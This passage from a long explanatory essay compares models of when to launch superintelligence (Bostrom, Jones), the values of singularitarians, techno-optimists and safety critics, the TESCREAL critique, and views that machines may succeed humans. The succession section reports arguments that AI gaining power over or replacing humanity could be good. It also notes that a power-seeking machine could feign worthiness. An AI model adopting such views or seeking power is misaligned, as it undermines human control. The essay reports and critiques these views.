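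Bostrom also considers developers who start out not knowing whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between, and who learn more from periodic tests. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. This benefit depends on developers being willing to act on a bad result.

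Effective treatments for ageing that arrived without AGI would strengthen the case for delay, because far fewer people would die in the meantime. In a scenario Bostrom models, where AGI is already available and the risk is 50 per cent, such a breakthrough lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He treats the breakthrough as a variation on his main model and does not estimate how likely it is. Someone who expects narrower AI systems to slow ageing should therefore want a longer delay than most of his tables show.

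### How expensive a short delay is

The constant death rate exaggerates the harm of short delays. A rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average life expectancy, but it implies that 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people die in the first year. That is more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. The model's figure is higher because it applies the same death rate every year, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now.

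With the actual death rate of about 0.73 per cent, his rule gives much longer waits. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by half each year, the best wait rises from 2.6 to 4.4 years. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from eight months to nearly 12 years. The 12-year figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would die at a faster rate as it aged. But the waits are still long enough to weaken the case for haste considerably, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

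The correction doesn't affect the 97 per cent limit, which depends only on average life expectancy. It also doesn't strengthen the case for delay if safety research makes no progress, since a delay then causes deaths without preventing any.

### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom says Bostrom influenced his views on AI about as much as anyone, but he finds the 2026 paper appalling. He objects first that Bostrom counts only existing people, after building much of his reputation on the importance of future ones. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the other perspective for later work, but Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for which half he chose to publish first.

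Bostrom's choice of a person-affecting view is less of a reversal than Haggstrom suggests, since Bostrom said in 2003 that such a view would favour more speed. It is also reasonable to work out what a moral view implies without endorsing it. But Bostrom presents the comparison with surgery as the right way to think about superintelligence, not just the right way for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

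Haggstrom's second objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they themselves live. Bostrom allows for love of family but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born, as Haggstrom does. He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

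Haggstrom therefore wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation is very likely to succeed. A majority could still impose the risk on everyone else, but he accepts this because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban.

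Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The best date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off, and later if a person who reaches about 70 is thought to have had a full life. Bostrom rejects the full-life view, partly because of a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

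Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but readers may forget this. Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", although he added that a pause might make sense at the very end. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Haggstrom had worried that the paper would encourage the company's chief executive, Amodei, to press ahead.

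### Jones on wealth, health and extinction

Bostrom measures almost everything in years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones also asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. In this model, people should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

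The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit.

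If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all for either value of *γ*. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the model can show how sensitive the decision is to its assumptions, but not what anyone should do.

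His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking. In one version AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and in the other it immediately makes consumption infinite. For each, he also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
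|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people soon have most of what consumption can give them. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. This suggests that Andreessen has a stronger case when he writes about saving lives than when he promises a thousandfold increase in energy.

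The research on income and happiness described earlier found that each doubling of income brought roughly the same improvement, which fits a *γ* of about 1. But Jones shows that anyone who accepts this value should risk almost certain extinction for infinite consumption. He finds that unappealing and notes that many economists use higher values. The happiness studies also compare richer people with poorer ones, so they are little help in judging how much wealth would make up for a risk of death.

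### Why counting the future can favour both sides

Jones's most surprising result is that giving more weight to future generations can raise the highest acceptable risk. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, discounting the future less lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

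Jones's conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's because they compare different things. In Jones's model, people who turn AI down never get it, so every later generation loses its benefits. In *Astronomical Waste*, people who delay still get the technology and lose only the years of waiting. Concern for future people is therefore a strong reason to accept a delay that improves safety. It can also be a reason to oppose a permanent ban, if AI would greatly improve their lives.

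Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses, and said that some pauses were worthwhile once the code was corrected.

Jones's and Bostrom's models also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each individual faces the same chance of dying. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and that they might accept less risk than his figures allow. In Bostrom's models, death is the worst possible outcome. If a badly aligned system could leave people alive in misery, the acceptable risk would be lower still.

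### The inputs in dispute

Optimists and safety critics could accept the same formula and still disagree, because they put different numbers into it. The table shows how many people alive today a one-year delay would save on average under each of four sets of assumptions.

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk removed by a year's delay | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | a tenth | 8.2 million |
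| 20% | a hundredth | 16.4 million |
| 20% | a tenth | 164 million |
| 20% | none | 0 |

If AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, delay saves lives on balance only when the risk is 20 per cent and a year's delay removes a tenth of it. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, or 6 million, delay also saves lives on balance in the first two cases. So even someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent has a reason to wait if the year is well used and the medical gains are modest.

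But people can't choose the risk and the benefits independently. Jones told SIEPR that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet and might also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his paper, he argues that AI is most likely to threaten extinction in the same circumstances where it would bring enormous gains. An optimist who expects AI to end ageing therefore needs a separate reason to think such a powerful system would be safe.

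How much of the risk a delay would remove gets less attention than the size of the risk, but it matters just as much. A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to learn how to align it or to prepare for it. It could increase the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. Someone can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still oppose a pause, because they think it would not reduce the danger.

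How much weight to give future people is a moral question that better forecasts can't settle. If 100 billion future people count as much as people alive today, a year's delay saves about 108 million lives in the first case and 216 million in the second. The delay would then be worthwhile in both cases, even if AI would otherwise prevent every death. But a delay that doesn't reduce the risk saves nobody, however many future people we count.

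## The values behind the two positions

Two people can agree on how much good AI could do and how dangerous it is, yet disagree about whether to build it, because they value different things. Singularitarians set out their values in lists of principles around 2000. The main text for techno-optimists is Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto.

### What singularitarians want

Singularitarians took many of their values from the Extropians. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defines extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. Max More was president of the Extropy Institute, and Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes his principles as the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism. The 1998 version has seven:

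- Perpetual Progress: seek more intelligence, more wisdom and an indefinite lifespan.
- Self-Transformation: improve oneself morally and intellectually as well as physically.
- Practical Optimism: expect good results and work for them.
- Intelligent Technology: use science to overcome natural limits.
- Open Society: protect free speech and experiment, and oppose authoritarian control.
- Self-Direction: think independently and take responsibility for one's choices.
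- Rational Thinking: prefer reason to faith, and question dogma.

More regards humanity as a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence, but he leaves each person free to decide whether and how to change. He denies that Extropians pursue technology for its own sake. He favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and, in the same passage, "surging ahead", but he gives no rule for choosing between caution and speed when a technology is both powerful and dangerous.

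Perpetual Progress replaced an earlier principle called Boundless Expansion. In *Re*, an email defending the change, More (2000) explained that the old name had made many people think of growth for its own sake, and that the new one emphasized improvement. Later wording, reprinted in The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, calls for growth "in healthy directions".

Yudkowsky treats four principles as part of the definition of a singularitarian:

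- Singularity: singularitarians picture the event differently, from fast economic growth that ends poverty to a world beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky thinks they should all do much the same work anyway.
- Activism: Yudkowsky grades how hard they work for it, at 25 per cent for helping when a chance arises, 50 for looking for chances and 80 for planning and creating them.
- Ultratechnology: the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology, without prophecy or magic.
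- Globalism: whatever they expect to happen to most of humanity, they must be willing to share it.

Globalism doesn't require unselfish motives. Yudkowsky compared it to libertarianism, which means wanting liberty for everyone, whatever the reason. People can work for the Singularity because they want to become gods, so long as they believe everyone else can too. Someone who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity "out in the cold" is not a singularitarian. Yudkowsky feared that if such people took over the movement, others would rightly call its members Nazis.

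His other principles describe most singularitarians but are not part of the definition. Under Apotheosis, he hopes for "endless growth for every human being" and an end to child abuse, tyranny and every other evil, though he adds that this can never be a promise. Under Solidarity, he argues that someone will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also thought that dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age.

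Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality". A Neanderthal could not have followed today's moral arguments, and he thought he would have got everything wrong himself without what he had learned in the previous five years. He inferred that people still have important arguments to discover, and that greater minds might discover them. This is a good reason for moral humility, but it supports building a superintelligence only if a cleverer mind would also act on the moral truths it found. He had once been sure that it would. By 2001 he considered this only "probably true", and he did not know whether such a mind's ethics would resemble kindness.

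Under Independence, he holds that no leader or organisation has authority over singularitarians unless they grant it. Under Nonsuppression, he opposes banning the development of any technology. This includes nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale), even though he expected it to cause a planetwide war. His reasons were partly tactical. Some transhumanists feared AI and loved nanotechnology, while others felt the reverse, and he thought they would achieve nothing if they sabotaged each other.

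He also had an ethical reason, which was that people with evolved emotions can't trust themselves to judge which technologies to stop. But people who build a technology can misjudge it just as badly, so the same distrust is a reason for them to be careful too.

### What techno-optimists want

Andreessen puts growth first. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that societies, like sharks, grow or die. He says growth can come from a larger population, natural resources or technology. He adds that developed countries are losing population and that resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going forever.

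He wants markets to direct this growth. Following the economist David Friedman, he says that people do things for others only out of love, for money or because they are forced to. He chooses money because, in his view, love doesn't scale and force has failed. He thinks markets work even when people are selfish, and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system, because profits create the wealth that pays for it.

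Andreessen also admires ambition, aggression, persistence, courage and "leaps into the unknown", which he lists among his "technological values". His ideal is the Greek one of *eudaimonia* through *arete*, which he translates as "flourishing through excellence". He thinks people get more lasting satisfaction from building something new or becoming better versions of themselves than from wealth or fame. This helps explain why he objects to a universal basic income, since he believes people need to be useful and proud. But it also gives him a reason to share the fear that people would lose their purpose if AI did all the useful work.

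Andreessen adapts lines from an older manifesto without naming it, writing that "technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909 said this of poetry. Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote it, later supported Mussolini, and Andreessen includes him among his patron saints. Andreessen also lists authoritarianism among his enemies, so he seems to have adopted Marinetti's taste for struggle but not his politics.

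The other enemies include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, experts who never suffer for their mistakes, and the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology when its dangers are uncertain. The list ends with Nietzsche's Last Man, a comfortable creature who no longer strives for anything. Few people would defend stagnation or cartels. But Andreessen also blames "risk management" and "trust and safety" for demoralising society, and says people who hold such ideas suffer from resentment. Resentment may explain why some of them hold these views, but it doesn't show that the views are wrong.

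Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but Fortune calls his manifesto a political and economic tract in defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Fortune is right, because whether markets or governments should direct an economy is a political question. Andreessen also claims to hold the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which takes people as they are, but the next part of his manifesto is entitled "Becoming Technological Supermen".

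### Facts, values and calls to action

The philosopher John Danaher's 2022 paper *Techno-optimism* defines techno-optimism as the stance that "technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad". This stance combines a factual claim about what technology does with a value claim about what is good. Andreessen adds that people should speed technology up.

People can accept one of these without the others. Suppose AI would let people live to 150. Someone might agree but deny that such long lives are good, while someone else might think they are good but still oppose building the AI quickly because it could also kill everyone. Many safety critics take the second position, so they don't have to dispute Andreessen's history of technology or his wish for abundance.

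Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are hard to justify, partly because the effects of future technology are difficult to predict. He defends a modest version based on human agency, in which technology can help good prevail if people work to make it do so. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, takes a similar view in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* He calls himself a techno-optimist, but he thinks this means working for a good future instead of declaring it inevitable.

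Danaher's definition is demanding because it requires the world to be good on balance, not just better than before. Someone who expected technology to halve the world's suffering but thought the bad would still outweigh the good would not count as an optimist. A simpler test is whether a technology's possible effects, weighted by their likelihood, make it preferable to going without it. By this test, someone who gave AI an 80 per cent chance of improving life and a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction would normally be a pessimist, even though she thought it would probably go well.

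*Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, an essay responding to the manifesto, says Andreessen got many things right but argues that technology became so powerful over the last century that straightforward techno-optimism no longer fits. It proposes "techno-humanism" as an alternative.

### What the groups share

Safety critics have no single manifesto, so their column in this table gives views that are common among them.

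| | Singularitarians | Techno-optimists | Safety critics | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is valued? | Intelligence and endless personal growth | Economic growth, abundance and achievement | Human survival and control over the future | Partly: all want longer and better lives |
| For whom? | Everyone, and perhaps new kinds of mind | Everyone, including a much larger population | People alive now and, for many, future generations | Mostly: all want the benefits to reach everyone |
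| Who decides? | Individuals, without a central authority | Inventors, buyers and sellers | Governments, or the public as a whole | No |
| Attitude to risk | Accept it, since waiting is also dangerous | Welcome it as part of progress | Avoid risks from which humanity could not recover | No |
| Human nature | A stage to go beyond | Flawed, but capable of greatness | Divided; some would also enhance people | No |
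| Markets | Useful, but not an end in themselves | The best way to run a technological economy | Useful, but competition can make AI companies careless | Partly: most accept markets for ordinary goods |

The singularitarian view of markets in the table is More's. An earlier version of his principles, reproduced in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy*, included "Spontaneous Order", meaning decentralised, voluntary cooperation. More (1998) says in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that he replaced it with "Open Society". Under the new principle, exchange is still preferable to compulsion, but he says that Extropians treat no particular economic structure as an ultimate end.

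The groups also share assumptions that people outside these debates might find surprising. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan compares Andreessen with the later Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop. Both think human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

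The disagreement about who decides is harder to resolve. Max More wants people to try out new ways of living "with the consent of those involved", and to be free to leave. This works for someone who takes a memory drug or joins a commune, but nobody can leave a world that contains a superintelligence. Andreessen defends markets on the grounds that a trade takes place only if both sides benefit, but this leaves out the bystanders whom AI could harm. Yudkowsky's Globalism discourages selfishness by making the builders share everyone else's fate, but it gives the others no vote, which Haggstrom thinks they should have.

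### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that these values and the push to build AGI have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, whose followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the 2024 paper in which they make this argument.

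Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, and effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Longtermists consider effects on the distant future to be among the most important concerns in ethics. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on modern eugenics.

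Some evidence supports the connection. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies Gebru and Torres's argument to AI safety and adds that the movements rely on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ. It also draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the utopia the movements promise to all humanity leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

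An idea can have bad origins and still be true. Statisticians, for example, still use methods that the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed. The charge that today's movements descend from eugenics is serious if they have kept what was wrong with it, above all its coercion and its ranking of people by worth.

The movements' own writers reject coercion. Max More would improve others only by voluntary means that respect their autonomy, and Yudkowsky excludes anyone who wants the Singularity for a chosen few. The charge that they rank people by intelligence has more force. Andreessen writes that "smart people and smart societies outperform less smart ones" on virtually every measure, and Yudkowsky wrote of the "sovereignty of intelligence". Andreessen insists that technology is open to people of any race or religion, and neither writer says that less intelligent people matter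 less. But someone who treats intelligence as the source of nearly everything good could easily come to think they do. *Whose Safety?* is also right that promising benefits to everyone doesn't ensure that everyone receives them.

Brennan grants that the acronym helps outsiders notice common assumptions, but objects that Torres treats the seven movements as one ideology. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres also accuses longtermists of sacrificing living people for a distant paradise. Brennan answers that anyone who worries about climate change also cares about people who don't exist yet, and that large effective altruist funders also support charities that help living people. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within 30 years.

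*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is murder as an expression of a longtermist obligation. This reading seems mistaken, because he means the deaths of people who are alive now or will be soon.

Brennan also attacks Torres's alternative, which is to slow or halt technological innovation. Through most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and many disabled people would die without modern technology. This is a strong objection to stopping all innovation. But Brennan's essay never addresses the charge about eugenics, which someone can accept without wanting to give up life-saving technology.

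### A doctrine of technological supremacy

Some critics care more about how powerful people use these ideas than about where the ideas came from. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He uses "techno-supremacy doctrine" to mean an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems.

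He marked sentences that expressed or opposed the doctrine, weighted them by importance and adjusted the totals for length. A text's adherence score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Its balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so an evenly split text scores a half. A text with 10 points for and 5 against scores 5 on adherence and a third on balance.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided, and his manifesto was the only text that acknowledged no concerns. A 2023 text by Amodei on safety policy leaned furthest in the opposite direction. Pérez-Urbina classed Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because he combines high hopes with remedies that don't depend on technology. Five of the seven authors became more favourable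 to the doctrine over time.

In the other 13 texts, the authors acknowledged a risk and then played it down, justified it or proposed more technology to deal with it. Pérez-Urbina finds the last response especially insidious because, with repetition, readers may come to see technology as the natural remedy for any harm it causes.

The study usefully describes rhetoric, but its scores can't show whether an author's trust in technology is excessive. An author scores higher on the doctrine for refuting a criticism, even if the refutation is correct, and for proposing a technical fix, even if the fix works. Pérez-Urbina describes the scores as heuristics, and two texts per author are too few to show how anyone's beliefs have changed.

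Like Fisher and Severini, *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects to treating AGI as inevitable. It criticises two essays for doing so and for making opposition look like resistance to moral progress. In Danaher's terms, such an essay passes off a call to action as a statement of fact.

### The comparison with religion

Torres calls TESCREALism "a new, secular religion" whose followers hope to build heaven in this world. *Whose Safety?* adds that TESCREALism, like Christianity, depends on a choice between utopia and apocalypse, and that fear of the apocalypse drives its followers to build AGI first. This description fits some company founders better than it fits the later Yudkowsky.

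The movements have invited comparison with religion. "Apotheosis" means becoming a god, and Andreessen says he is "here to bring the good news" before he names his saints. In a note on Andreessen's Substack, Max Olson, a sympathetic reader, asks whether the ideology is "slowly moving toward religion status".

Yudkowsky expected the charge of religion and answered it by distinguishing pressing a button from chanting a spell. He would accept singularitarians with religious motives if they kept religion out of the engineering. Max More argues that faith makes people passive because they wait for an outside force to solve their problems, while practical optimists have to do the work themselves. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and is "all for religion" if that makes a movement a religion.

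These replies show that people can hope for a better world without being irrational. The comparison is damaging only if believers ignore evidence against their hopes, and their record on this is mixed. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the central question, but Andreessen doesn't say in his manifesto what evidence would persuade him to slow down.

### How many people share the optimism

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,400 American adults and 1,000 AI experts in the United States in 2024, 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Experts may understand the technology better, but many also earn their living from it. The two groups agreed more about control. Over half of each wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives,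 and over half of each worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

When Pew surveyed the public again in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. People in many other countries were less worried. Across 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, the median share who were mainly concerned was 34 per cent. These figures predate the events of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

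In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Some of them might count as pessimists under the test that weighs each outcome by its probability.

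## The view that machines may succeed humans

Most optimists assume that AI should be good for people. A small minority think that intelligence or consciousness matters wherever it occurs, so a future in which machines succeed humans could be a good one. They mean different things by succession. Machines might hold most of the power while people live on beside them, people might dwindle or merge with machines over generations, or machines might kill everyone. Hardly any advocates defend the last outcome, but several of their arguments would permit it.

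### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human culture was becoming able to evolve without human genes, and that machines would eventually carry it forward alone. He expected these machines to replace the human race, and thought people could be proud of them as descendants. In *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

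Moravec also described how people might join their successors. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, runs a program that behaves the same way, and removes the layer once the patient agrees that nothing has changed. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. Moravec thought the patient would survive because he considered a person to be a pattern of activity, regardless of what matter carries it.

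Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but machines could take people's place while those people were still alive and wanted to keep it. This difference makes the comparison of machines with children less comforting.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly used a similar idea against Elon Musk. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls hearing the two argue at a party in California. By his account, Page saw digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of speciesism, or favouring his own species simply because he belongs to it. Musk has also told the story, but Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public, and his considered view may be more careful than what he said at the party.

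The charge would be fair against someone who thought a conscious machine's suffering didn't matter. But Musk could care about such machines, and object to their displacing people without thinking they matter less than people.

### Sutton's argument

The most prominent advocate today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. He gave a four-step argument to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025:

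1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to AI-augmented people is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the step from intelligence to power is open to doubt. Physicists who design a country's bombs don't govern it, because power also depends on law, numbers and control of the weapons. A much larger gap in intelligence might overcome these obstacles. The conclusion is also very broad, since Kurzweil's merger of people with machines would count as succession.

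Sutton then asks his listeners to take the universe's point of view. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing things that can themselves design. Animals and plants reproduce without understanding how they work, but he expects people to understand the minds they design and so be able to change them much faster. Today's AI systems don't fit this description well, because companies train them without fully understanding the result. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

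Patel objected that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, he said, but nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He wanted to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and warned people against feeling entitled to control the future because they were here first. He added that change should be voluntary. This concession is important because people who don't want successors will not have chosen succession if it comes only because nobody can prevent it.

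Sutton's confidence varies with the occasion. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he called the outcome an "unalloyed good", though he thought superintelligent agents were several decades away. In September he told Patel that succession could also turn out badly. That month, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he blamed public fear partly on the politicisation of AI. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* also reports his claim that creating machines that design new things is part of humanity's role in the universe.

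In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in February, Sutton (2026) argued that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability is only a reason to prepare for something, as people do for earthquakes, not to be proud of it.

He also has a moral argument that doesn't depend on inevitability. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it may be right to treat some AIs more as citizens than as tools, and wrong to keep powerful ones as slaves. He exempts systems such as self-driving vehicles. If he is right, making a machine Vinge's "willing slave" would wrong it, but only if it has interests of its own.

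### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He wants a successor to be conscious and able to keep developing and creating new kinds of value. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco, which was covered by Wired.

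Faggella considers the current race to build advanced AI reckless, and he doesn't assume that the machine that wins it will be a worthy successor. Someone can therefore hope for succession and still agree with safety critics that companies are moving too fast. But his standard is very hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness and a machine that wanted power would have reason to seem worthy of it. People would also disagree about what makes a successor worthy, and his definition doesn't settle whose judgement should count.

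### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism has a more impersonal version of this view. Its founder, the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon, is better known as Beff Jezos, the name used in Manifold's interview with him, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He writes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, and converting it to entropy roughly means spreading it out as waste heat.

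On this account, living things replicate because more copies use up energy faster, intelligence helps them find more of it, and capitalism does the same for a whole civilisation. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract more energy, and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist because he thinks intelligence must move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars.

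The physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. They compare the chances that it will move from one starting state to either of two others, A and B. In simplified notation, their result is

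ln(*P*_A/*P*_B) = Δln Ω + Δln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where ln is the natural logarithm and Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The terms on the right are:

- Ω, the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the state.
- *R*, the chance that the process would run in reverse.
- Ψ, the average heat that the system gives off on its way to the state.
- Φ, a correction for how much that heat fluctuates.

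If everything else is equal, the system will more probably reach the state whose formation reliably gives off more heat.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three states, with equal barriers to its left and right. Without an outside force, it is equally likely to hop either way. An outside force then makes the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together, by half the barrier's height. If the barrier is ten times the typical thermal energy, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right at the most favourable moment, and about 27 times as likely on average. The hop to the left gives off heat and the hop to the right gives off none, so the exponential preference holds at least in this model.

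But they built the example so that the other terms would cancel. In most systems, disorder and the difficulty of reaching a state also matter, and Perunov and colleagues say that matter need not maximise the heat it gives off. Ψ also measures the heat given off on the way to a state, which may differ from the energy the system uses once it is there. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which chemicals came to absorb less work than before. The theory therefore does not generally predict a civilisation that uses ever more energy.

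*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay about e/acc's use of England's theory, accepts his derivation but doubts that it can predict much. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and turns it into heat without any life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy.

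The link between dissipation and success in biology is also weak. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells. In their model, kinesin worked most efficiently at an intermediate concentration of fuel, and fuel beyond that level increased dissipation but reduced efficiency. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes the usual reading of an earlier result by England. He argues that replication and decay are separate physical processes, so no universal law can connect their rates to the energy they dissipate.

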